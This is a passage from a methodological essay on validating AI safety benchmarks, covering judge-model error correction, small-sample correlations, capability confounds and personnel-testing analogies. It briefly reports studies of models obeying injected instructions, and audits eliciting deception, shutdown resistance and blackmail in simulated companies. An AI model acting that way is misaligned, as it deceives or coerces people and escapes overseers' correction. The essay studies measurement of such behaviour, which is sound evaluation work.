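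Jin and colleagues also compared the main judge with the average of their three experts. The rank correlations were 0.777 for the dialogues and 0.627 for the answers, and they conclude that the judge is good enough to rank models. But the experts rated only about four items of each kind per model, too few to give each model a dependable expert score, so the study never checked the ranking of models against the experts. The harm scores are also open to doubt because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for the other families. The twelve models' average harm scores all lie within 8.6 points of one another, so an extra five or six points could move a GPT model most of the way across the ranking.

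### How much twelve models can show

Validating the benchmark itself requires models, and the developer has only twelve. If their scores and ratings correlate at 0.8, the usual way to find a confidence interval is to transform the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.8) / (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 1.10.

The standard error of z is 1/√(12 − 3), or 0.33, so the 95 per cent interval for z runs from about 0.45 to 1.75. This corresponds to a correlation between 0.42 and 0.94. Across that interval, the benchmark accounts for between 18 and 88 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings.

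Adding prompts won't narrow the interval much if each model's score is already precise, because there are only twelve models. With the same observed correlation, the developer would need about 27 models to raise the lower end to 0.6 and about 75 to raise it to 0.7. Few developers could afford to have experts attack 75 models, but several developers could pool their ratings if they agreed on a common protocol.

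Even the interval from 0.42 to 0.94 is too narrow if some of the models are related, because the calculation treats all twelve as independent. Models from one company often share training data, safety methods and filters. The twelve in FUSE came from four families: four Claude models, four GPT models, three from DeepSeek and one from Kimi. If these twelve provided only as much information as six independent models, the interval around 0.8 would run from about −0.03 to 0.98.

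Differences between model families can also produce a high correlation when the benchmark ranks the models within each family wrongly. Suppose four companies each supply three models, and the benchmark and the experts agree exactly on the companies' average scores, which are 10, 30, 50 and 70. Within each company, the benchmark scores the models 5 points below the average, at the average and 5 points above it, while the experts give the same three scores in the reverse order. The correlation over all twelve models is 0.94, although the benchmark reverses the experts' order within every company. A customer choosing between companies might find this benchmark good enough, but a developer using it to check whether its new model is safer than its previous one would get the wrong answer.

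The developer should plot the models by family and report how well the scores and ratings agree within each one. It can also leave out one family at a time and recalculate the correlation. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when one company's models are left out, the result depends mainly on the difference between those models and the rest.

### Order and level

Whether a model reaches a pass mark depends on the level of its scores, and a correlation ignores level. In FUSE, the judge and the experts agreed much better on order than on level. On the dialogues, where a high score out of 100 means that the model resisted, the judge's average was 82.5 and the experts' was 58.7. On the single answers, where a high score means more dangerous content, the averages were 60.4 and 42.0. By the experts' standard, the judge was 23.8 points too lenient on the dialogues and 18.4 points too severe on the single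 answers, even though its scores correlated with theirs at 0.777 and 0.627. The ICC(2,1) between judge and experts was only about 0.51 on both tasks.

If the developer adopts a pass mark of 75 for resistance because its experts regard 75 as acceptable, the average dialogue passes with the judge and fails with the experts. Raising the judge's pass mark by 23.8 points, to about 99, would not fix this, because the gap between the judge's scores and the experts' varies. Its median was 3.5 points for dialogues that most of the experts called safe, 33.2 for borderline ones and 46.0 for unsafe ones. At those medians, the judge would give 81 to an unsafe dialogue that the experts score at 35, passing it at the 75 mark, and 93.5 to a safe dialogue that they score at 90, failing it at the 99 mark.

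The changing gap also shrinks the difference in scores between good and bad models. The judge overrates the safety of unsafe dialogues the most, so the models that produce the most of them gain the most. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

A developer who needs a pass mark should set it on the judge's own scale. Its experts could label each transcript in a varied set as acceptable or unacceptable. For each possible mark, the developer could then count how many unacceptable transcripts would pass and how many acceptable ones would fail. It has to check the chosen mark on new transcripts, because it will have picked the one that works best on the first set. If the decision is about whole models, the experts need to pass or fail whole models too, which brings back the problem of having only twelve models.

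### Correcting for the judge's errors

When the score is a rate and the judge's error rates are known, the developer can turn the earlier formula round:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two models with observed rates of 13.5 and 22.5 per cent, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 and (0.225 − 0.15) / 0.75, which both equal 10 per cent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Epidemiologists have used it since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction works only if the judge is better than chance, meaning that its TPR exceeds its FPR.

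The error rates are estimated from a sample of answers that people have labelled, so the corrected rate is uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting interval. With 2,000 benchmark answers from the first model and labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, a simplified version of the formula gives a margin of about 5 points either side of the corrected rate of 10 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate (FPR), because nine in ten answers are harmless and an error in the FPR affects all of them. Labelling 180 harmless and 20 harmful answers instead would reduce the margin to about 4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between harmful and harmless answers.

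Estimating one pair of error rates and applying it to every model saves labels, but it can distort comparisons between models. In the example, the pooled rates would be a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.10. The corrected figures would then be 4.4 per cent for the first model and 15.6 per cent for the second, so the correction would widen the gap between their automated scores even though their true rates are the same.

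Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real data, using biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where its TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Because the correction divides by the difference between TPR and FPR, a small difference magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

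Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias in Fiedler's example but left an interval more than 100 points wide. A method that did better starts from the rate in the human-labelled answers and uses the judge only to adjust it, giving the judge less weight the worse it performs. This method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the difference between the judge's TPR and FPR for each model, with an interval, and to weaken their claims when that difference is small or varies between models.

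The labelled answers must also resemble the ones being corrected. In the MLCommons study, Maple and colleagues checked the judge models against human labels and found that they passed 16.4 per cent of the hazardous answers and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. The benchmark's overall unsafe rate on ordinary prompts was 11.08 per cent. With these numbers, the formula gives an impossible true rate of about −59 per cent. A judge that flags 37.9 per cent of safe answers could hardly produce an unsafe rate as low as 11 per cent, so those error rates can't describe the benchmark as a whole. Presumably the labelled answers were harder to classify than a typical benchmark answer.

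### When the attacks and the models change

Developers of judge models usually report high agreement with people on a held-out set of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined whether four published judges kept that accuracy when the attacks and the tested models changed. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. They balanced the data so that half the answers for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

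The judges did only slightly better than that on average, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack. On unmodified requests, one judge correctly classified 45 per cent of the answers from a small Llama model and 58 per cent of those from a larger Gemma model. A different cut-off would not have helped much. Another judge's chance of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on the Llama model's answers, depending on the attack.

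The judges' near-chance accuracy applies only to the hard cases. The researchers labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. If 90 per cent of a benchmark's answers are refusals that any judge gets right, and a judge is right about 55 per cent of the rest, its overall accuracy is 95.5 per cent. A judge can therefore show high agreement in the original validation and still perform near chance on the hard cases.

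Hard cases have a disproportionate effect on an attack success rate, because the rate counts the flagged answers. Of the 6,642 answers the fifth judge flagged, people rated 1,437 (22 per cent) as harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The labellers were not especially forgiving, since they counted partial compliance as harmful and did not consider whether the instructions would work. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers allowed for false alarms.

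A panel of judge models is not a safe substitute for expert labels either. On several requests, the four judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, and when three misjudged an answer, the fourth usually did too. The researchers could raise average accuracy from 57 to 70 per cent by keeping only the 41 of the 100 requests that the judges handled best. But a developer who did this would be choosing test requests because they are easy to score, and might leave out the dangers its experts care about most.

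Error rates from the developer's first twelve models may not apply to the thirteenth, because the model is different and the red team will probably have found new attacks since the last round. Before using the benchmark's score in the release decision, the developer should have experts label a sample of the new model's answers, including some that the judge passed. Labeling a couple of hundred answers would take far less time than a full red-team exercise, so the benchmark can still save the experts most of their work.

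## Other explanations of a high correlation

Suppose the developer has taken all these steps, and the benchmark's scores for the twelve models correlate closely with the experts' ratings. The scores and ratings may still reflect something other than the safety property the developer wants to measure. For example, more capable models may do better on both, or both may leave out the same kinds of harm.

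### Two very different tests with almost the same ranking

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which ranked 15 models from four companies by their behaviour in ordinary chats. Each model wrote a new final reply to 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without a list of faults to look for. WildChat also gives a rough forecast of how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use.

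Sheahan and Carroll compared this ranking with one from Petri, an automated audit that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, an AI agent leads the tested model through long invented scenarios with simulated users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic designed the scenarios to bring out behaviour such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down. The Petri results came from a chart in *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic. Some points on the chart had no labels, so the researchers inferred those models' names from their release dates.

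Across the eleven models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Those figures are consistent with one model being two places higher in one ranking than in the other, with the rest in the same order. If the models are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation is about 0.90 to 0.99, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

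Such close agreement is surprising because the tests have little in common. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user turns, and in 3 per cent the user just said hello. Few of them could have given a model a chance to resist a shutdown.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. WildChat scores may reflect a broad safety trait that also affects how models behave when the stakes are high. If so, a cheap test on everyday chats can rank models by their risk of serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, both WildChat scores and Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, badly judged refusals and failure to follow instructions. In that case, neither ranking is good evidence about the risk of serious misbehaviour.

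### Checking what a test should not correlate with

Convergent evidence, such as a benchmark's agreement with experts, is much stronger when combined with discriminant evidence, such as low correlations with measures of other properties. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

The developer could have both the benchmark and the experts score each model twice, once for helping with toxins and once for insulting users. Suppose the benchmark's toxin scores correlate at 0.75 with the experts' toxin ratings. If the same toxin scores also correlate at 0.70 with the experts' insult ratings, the benchmark probably measures something much more general than help with toxins. A correlation of 0.20 with the insult ratings would make the 0.75 far more convincing as evidence that the benchmark measures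 help with toxins.

Desai and colleagues adapted this approach in their study of 56 benchmarks, after setting aside eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. For a few benchmarks that looked mislabelled, they tested whether each one ranked models more like the benchmarks with the same label or more like those in another group.

The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, failed this check. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.23. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release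 a model. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any of the groups of capability benchmarks tested.

### General capability

A safety benchmark can agree with expert ratings because a model's general capability affects both. For example, a more capable model may see through a disguised request that fools a weaker one, which improves both its benchmark score and its expert rating. A weak model may also look safe on both because it tries to help an attacker and fails. *Safetywashing* (2024), an analysis of dozens of models, found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the same work, puts the share at around half.

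The developer can check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures would agree among equally capable models. If the benchmark (B), the experts' ratings (E) and a capability score (C) have the pairwise correlations r(BE), r(BC) and r(EC), the partial correlation is

(r(BE) − r(BC) × r(EC)) / √((1 − r(BC)²)(1 − r(EC)²)).

Suppose the benchmark and the ratings correlate at 0.80. If each also correlates with capability at 0.85, their partial correlation controlling for capability is 0.0775 / 0.2775, or about 0.28, so most of the agreement disappears. If each correlates with capability at only 0.30, the partial correlation is 0.78.

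Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied this check to benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. They audited four:

- R-Judge asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

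The team ran the official code on up to 22 models and measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They ranked the models on every measure, removed the part of each safety ranking that the knowledge ranking predicted, and correlated what was left.

The largest partial correlation with another safety test was +0.72, between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, across 19 models. When the researchers resampled the eight developers behind those models, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two further models had failed to complete AgentHarm's tool-using tasks, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have included zero. Knowledge was unlikely to explain the correlation, because it correlated at only +0.08 with the jailbreak results.

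Wang and colleagues treat the +0.72 as convergent evidence about harmful compliance, which both tests measure, not about general safety. AgentHarm's partial correlation with a test of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios was only +0.13. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score as safe because it lacks skill. Among the 18 models with scores on the three most widely completed benchmarks, the safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that correctly labelled only 4 per cent of R-Judge's harmless records.

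The scoring rule can determine whether a benchmark tracks capability at all. R-Judge's official score, F1, correlated at +0.76 with MMLU, whereas the share of harmless records that a model recognised correlated at only +0.16. F1 combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model flags, with precision, the share of flagged records that are unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

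Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is 0.690, higher than that of five of the 21 models tested, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The developer should try similar trivial strategies on its own benchmark. If a model that refuses everything would get the highest scores from both the benchmark and the experts, their agreement may mostly reflect how readily models refuse.

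Partial correlations need at least as many models as ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues at first found a trade-off between AgentHarm safety and recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models the correlation was +0.02, and a quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The adjustment also depends on the capability measure. MMLU and GPQA do not test planning or tool use, so controlling for those scores leaves any effect of these abilities in place. And if capability makes models safer, controlling for it removes some of the safety the developer wanted to measure.

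Release date raises a similar problem for the WildChat and Petri rankings. Leike describes newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as better aligned than their predecessors, and Sheahan and Carroll saw a similar trend in their scores. Any two tests on which newer models score better will produce similar rankings. If both rankings correlated at 0.90 with release order, the partial correlation between them, controlling for release order, would still be 0.86. If both correlated at 0.98, it would be only 0.32, with an interval from about −0.39 to 0.79. Comparing models that different companies released within a few weeks of each other would be a more direct check.

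### The same judge or the same rubric

Scores on two tests can correlate because the same judge model produced both. Suppose the tests measure unrelated faults, but the judge scores some models more harshly because of their writing style. If this harshness varies between models as much as each true fault rate does, half the variance in each score comes from the judge, and the two scores will correlate at 0.5.

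Desai and colleagues found signs of such an effect. They compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to see whether a shared concept or a shared scoring method better predicted similar model rankings. When they divided the benchmarks only into those scored by a judge model and all others, the regression coefficient was 0.53 for shared scoring and −0.06 for a shared concept. The rankings from a multiple-choice version of one refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from other refusal tests.

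Sheahan and Carroll repeated their WildChat scoring with a second judge, OpenAI's o3, and only five of 105 pairs of models changed order. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to explain the high correlation, though both judges came from OpenAI. Bias towards OpenAI's models is also a poor explanation, because it would tend to lower the agreement with a ranking from Anthropic.

A more serious possibility is that judges from different companies make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in several hundred pairs with known labels. The judges' errors correlated at 0.56 on a general set of pairs and at 0.60 on a set about safety. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges provide about as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4, independent ones. Kohli (2026),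 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar result outside safety. On tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Replacing one leading judge model with another is therefore a weak check. Hossain and colleagues found that leading judges shared far fewer errors with small open-weight judges than with each other, but the small ones were right only about two-thirds of the time. The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted labels. The developer could have people label a sample of answers from both tests, then check whether the two rankings still agree when they are based only on those labels.

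Human raters may also use the benchmark's rubric. If the red team scores transcripts with it, any safety problem the rubric leaves out will lower neither the benchmark score nor the experts' rating. The developer can test for this by asking a second group of experts to rate some of the transcripts without seeing the rubric.

### The same list of harms

Experts and benchmarks can also agree because they test for the same harms. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that every safety benchmark has a threat model, a fixed set of harms, attacks and settings that reflects the people who wrote it. Automated attackers search this set faster and more cheaply than people do, but they cannot detect that a harm is missing from it. A red team that works from the developer's list of harms has much the same limitation.

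Gaikwad's precedents come from cryptography and medicine. Academic cryptographers long judged systems by their mathematics, but a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human procedure. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. Decades later, researchers found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen almost three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

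To test the idea on a language model, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A judge model flagged none of the 75 English replies as unsafe, but flagged 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3 per cent). An English benchmark and an English-speaking red team could have agreed perfectly that the model handled these requests safely, and both would have missed the unsafe replies in other languages.

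The experiment is small, and no native speakers checked the labels. The significance test (p = 0.0013) assumes the 375 replies are independent, but they answer the same 75 requests in five languages. The harms came from an existing English list, so the result is stronger evidence that evaluators overlook languages than that they overlook whole kinds of harm.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five families in ten languages. Twenty-two of them, including every Grok configuration, failed most often in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0 per cent of the English prompts and 12.3 per cent of the Bengali ones, whereas GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. These results weaken any general rule that English tests understate risk, but they strengthen the case against relying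 on a single language. An English benchmark and an English-speaking red team would both overstate how much Grok and GPT models differ for users who write in Swahili.

Adding more experts with the same background will not reveal a gap they all share. The developer could instead ask people who know other languages and settings to list the harms they would expect, before they see the benchmark. It could then test the twelve models on the harms missing from the benchmark and see whether the ranking holds. Waiting for real incidents might not close the gap, because incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, as Gaikwad notes.

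### Ordinary faults that outweigh grave ones

An overall score can hide grave failures because ordinary ones are much more common. Suppose model A commits an ordinary fault in 10 per cent of conversations and a grave one in 0.1 per cent, while model B commits an ordinary fault in 12 per cent and never a grave one. Model A looks safer by total fault rate, at 10.1 per cent against 12 per cent. Model B would look safer only if each grave fault counted more than 20 times as much as an ordinary one. Experts who give one overall rating may also let ordinary faults outweigh grave ones without noticing, and would then agree with the benchmark.

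The WildChat ranking is open to this problem. Its judge recorded only whether a reply had any fault, so a made-up date counted as much as a dangerous lie. With 10,000 replies per model, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing at all. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that much larger samples have the same limit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

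It is less clear whether ordinary faults also dominate Petri's overall score. In Anthropic's first results, the average score for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 across models, while the scores for deceiving users, flattering them and encouraging their delusions were all below 0.08, so those three behaviours are unlikely to account for most of the overall score. That fits the second reading, but other grave behaviour, such as helping with serious crimes, could also have raised the total. The balance also depends on the choice of scenarios, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the share of scenarios that could bring out a given behaviour as "largely arbitrary".

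The evidence for a broad safety trait is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse others, as you would expect if a single trait were responsible. But their 61 configurations came from only 16 models at different settings, the pattern was much weaker on a second set of prompts, and refusal is only one part of safety. Wang and colleagues' audit found that the same 18 models ranked quite differently on three benchmarks of different kinds of agent safety.

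Anthropic's experience also suggests that specific faults can change independently of one another. Leike reports that targeted training reduced one kind of serious misbehaviour, which included blackmail in simulated companies, to essentially zero on Anthropic's tests. Anthropic has since found concerning behaviour in newly written scenarios, so the improvement did not extend to every related scenario.

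Separate scores would help show whether a broad trait or ordinary faults explain the agreement. *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, lists 38 built-in scoring dimensions. Researchers could rank the eleven models on only the gravest dimensions and compare that ranking with the WildChat ranking. They could also use the WildChat judge's written descriptions to calculate each model's rate of ordinary faults, and control for it. The WildChat ranking should then still predict grave misbehaviour among models with similar rates of ordinary faults if a broad trait explains the agreement, but the correlation should largely disappear if ordinary faults explain it.

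Eleven models are too few for a precise answer, so an experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train a model to make fewer factual errors and follow instructions better, without examples of deception or resistance to oversight, and then run both tests again. If its WildChat score and overall Petri score improved but its scores on the most serious dimensions stayed the same, ordinary faults would better explain the correlation.

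## How far concurrent studies have matched predictive ones in personnel testing

If the developer can rule out these other explanations, it will know that its benchmark and its experts agree about twelve models this month, but not whether that agreement predicts later incidents. Employers face a similar question with tests for job applicants, and personnel psychologists have published hundreds of results from both concurrent and predictive studies.

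### Testing employees or testing applicants

An employer can run a concurrent study in a few weeks. The employer tests current employees, asks supervisors to rate their work, and correlates the scores with the ratings. For a predictive study, the employer tests applicants, hires without looking at the scores, and collects the ratings months or years later. In practice, many employers look at the scores and hire mainly high scorers, so most low scorers never receive a rating.

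Psychologists long treated the concurrent study as second best. In *Concurrent and Predictive Validity Designs*, Barrett, Phillips and Alexander (1981) examined four objections to it:

- Missing persons: the study leaves out everyone the employer rejected, dismissed or lost.
- Range restriction: the people who remain differ less from one another than applicants do.
- Motivation and demography: employees have less at stake in the test than applicants, and may differ from them in age or background.
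- Job experience: time in the job may raise both test scores and performance.

The three psychologists concluded from existing data that these differences have little effect on the size of the validity coefficient. *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982* (Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues, 1984) cites a 1968 comparison that supports this conclusion. The comparison found almost identical coefficients in concurrent and predictive studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used to match people to jobs.

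Some of the effects might be small. Predictive studies also have missing people and restricted score ranges, because employers turn applicants away and new recruits leave. Experience distorts the correlation only if it is related to both test scores and job performance. Suppose scores and performance correlate at 0.28 among people with equal experience. The correlation among all employees is then 0.29 if experience correlates at 0.1 with each, and 0.34 if experience correlates at 0.3 with each.

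### The averages from 1984

In a meta-analysis, Schmitt and colleagues pooled results from 99 articles in the two leading journals of personnel psychology. They averaged overlapping coefficients, which reduced the total from 840 to 366, and weighted each by its sample size.

| Design | Coefficients | Total sample | Mean validity | Variance not explained by sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 153 | 17,838 | 0.341 | 82% |
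| Predictive, scores not used to hire | 99 | 90,552 | 0.296 | 86% |
| Predictive, scores used to hire | 114 | 124,960 | 0.259 | 96% |

The concurrent studies produced the highest average, although they are usually thought to underestimate validity. Schmitt and colleagues consider the first two averages roughly equivalent. They suggest that the third is lower because hiring by test score narrows the range of scores more than promotions and departures do. They also say that job experience may widen the range of scores and performance among employees, which would inflate the concurrent average.

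The closeness of the concurrent mean (0.341) and the predictive mean (0.296) depends largely on a single sample of 68,616 unskilled workers, which has three-quarters of the weight in the predictive mean. The criterion in that sample was turnover, meaning whether people left the job. The researchers' breakdown of turnover studies by type of test implies that the sample's coefficient was about 0.31. Without that sample, the other 98 predictive coefficients would average only about 0.25, well below the concurrent mean and no higher than the mean for studies that used the scores to hire.

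A second analysis gives the original reading more support. The team coded each coefficient by study design and correlated the codes with the size of the coefficients, apparently without weighting by sample size. The correlations were 0.16 for concurrent studies, zero for purely predictive ones and −0.17 for those that used the scores to hire. Concurrent coefficients therefore tend to be somewhat higher, but a study's design only weakly predicts the size of its coefficient.

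Individual results vary far more than the averages do. In the concurrent studies, chance variation from small samples accounted for less than a fifth of the total. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the underlying coefficients are normally distributed around the average of 0.341, about a third of them lie below 0.17 or above 0.51, so an employer can infer little about its own test from the average alone.

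The averages are also hard to compare because the concurrent and predictive studies used different tests, in different jobs, with different measures of success. If the concurrent studies used better tests, their average could equal the predictive one even though every test would have shown lower validity in a concurrent study than in a predictive one. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers need the same test and the same criterion in both kinds of study.

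### How selection shrinks a correlation

Range restriction is the objection that psychologists can treat most exactly. Let r be the correlation between test scores and performance among all applicants. Let u be the standard deviation of the scores among the people hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the employer hires by test score alone, the correlation among the people hired is

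r(restricted) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

If a test's scores correlate 0.6 with performance among applicants, and the scores of those hired have half the original spread, the correlation among those hired is 0.3 / √(0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.35. The test is no worse, because an extra point still goes with the same average improvement in performance. The correlation falls because the people hired have more similar scores, so other causes account for more of the differences in their work.

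An employer that knows both standard deviations can reverse the calculation. Writing U for 1/u,

r = U × r(restricted) / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r(restricted)²),

which turns 0.35 back into 0.6. Both formulas assume that performance rises with test scores in a straight line, and that it varies by the same amount around that line at every score. Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues, in *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, a paper from Amazon's hiring research group, call such assumptions strong, because nobody has performance data for the applicants who were turned away. AI developers have the same gap in their data for the models they never release.

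Selection can also distort a comparison between two tests. Using simulated data and a predictive study of firefighters, Henderson (2021) found that concurrent studies generally favour new tests over those an employer already uses. For example, an old test and a new one might each correlate at 0.40 with performance among applicants, and not at all with each other. If the employer hires the top half on the old test, that test's correlation among employees falls to about 0.25. The new test's correlation rises slightly, to 0.42, because selection has removed some of the variation in performance that the new test could not explain. A concurrent study would therefore make the old test look worth replacing, even though it predicts applicants' performance as well as the new one.

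### The dispute over correcting concurrent studies

Researchers who pool many studies often lack the standard deviations they need to correct each study's result. For decades they took the correction from the studies that reported standard deviations and applied it to the rest. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this practice had led the field to overestimate how well its tests work, and acknowledged that they had made the same mistake themselves.

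Sackett and colleagues point out that employers usually hired the employees in a concurrent study by some method other than the new test, such as an interview, so any restriction in the range of its scores is indirect. If the interview correlates at 0.5 with the test, and the employer hired the top 30 per cent of interviewees, the standard deviation of the test scores falls only to 0.90 of its value among applicants. Hiring the top half by the test itself would reduce it to 0.60. They found few pairs of selection methods that correlate above 0.5, and concluded that the right correction for most concurrent studies is under 10 per cent.

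Pooled analyses had often used much larger corrections. One covered 120 European studies of cognitive ability tests, 78 per cent of which tested current employees. Multiplying the spread of scores by 1.61, a figure based on 20 of the studies, and correcting for unreliable ratings raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62. When Sackett and colleagues reworked the published estimates for a wide range of selection methods, most fell by 0.10 to 0.20. They recommend leaving concurrent studies uncorrected in a meta-analysis unless there is credible information about the applicants.

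*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the reasoning and described settings in which indirect restriction would be severe. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that such settings are uncommon, and said they favour correction whenever the necessary data exist. Other critics point out that employers often revalidate a test they have been hiring with for years, which makes the restriction direct and possibly large. They also cite the similar averages of 1984 as evidence that restriction affects both designs about equally. That evidence is weak because the tests and criteria differed so much and one sample largely determined the predictive average.

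The spread of test scores alone can also understate the effect of restriction. Suppose that, among applicants, a test correlates with performance at 0.3 and an interview correlates with performance at 0.4. Among the top 30 per cent of interviewees, the test's correlation with performance drops to about 0.18, although the spread of its scores shrinks by only a tenth. Correcting for that shrinkage would raise the correlation only to 0.20. The rest of the loss arises because the interview has already screened out many of the weak performers whom the test would have identified.

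How well the two designs agree therefore depends on corrections that nobody can make with confidence. The 1984 average for studies that used the scores to hire was 0.259. Sackett and two other colleagues found that the spread of SAT scores among American colleges' applicants was 1.2 times that among their enrolled students. Correcting by that factor raises the 1984 average to 0.31, slightly below the concurrent mean of 0.341. A factor of 1.67, which corresponds to hiring the top half by test score alone, raises it to 0.41, clearly above the concurrent mean. The original articles rarely reported the standard deviations that would show which factor is closer to the truth.

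### Tests that people can fake

*Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) is the professional guidance of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), and the American Psychological Association has adopted it as policy. It distinguishes between tests of cognitive ability and self-reports, such as personality questionnaires. Concurrent and predictive studies should agree for cognitive abilities, which are stable in adults and hard to exaggerate on a test. They may diverge for self-reports, because applicants have much more reason to give flattering answers than employees who take part in a study.

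Faking reduces a test's validity when some people exaggerate more than others, but not when everyone exaggerates equally. If the amount of exaggeration varies as much as honest scores do, and is unrelated to either honest scores or performance, the correlation between scores and performance falls by about 30 per cent. That would lower the average for personality tests in the 1984 analysis from 0.15 to about 0.11.

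Most direct comparisons show some loss. In four samples, *Comparing applicants and incumbents* matched applicants with current employees in the same occupation and found that the applicants had higher personality scores and lower validity coefficients. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues pooled many such results in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* and found consistently higher validity when little depended on the answers. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 pairs of samples, each with one honest sample and one that had a motive or an instruction to fake. The average difference in validity was 0.05 for the least affected of the five main personality traits, which is a third of the 1984 average validity for personality tests.

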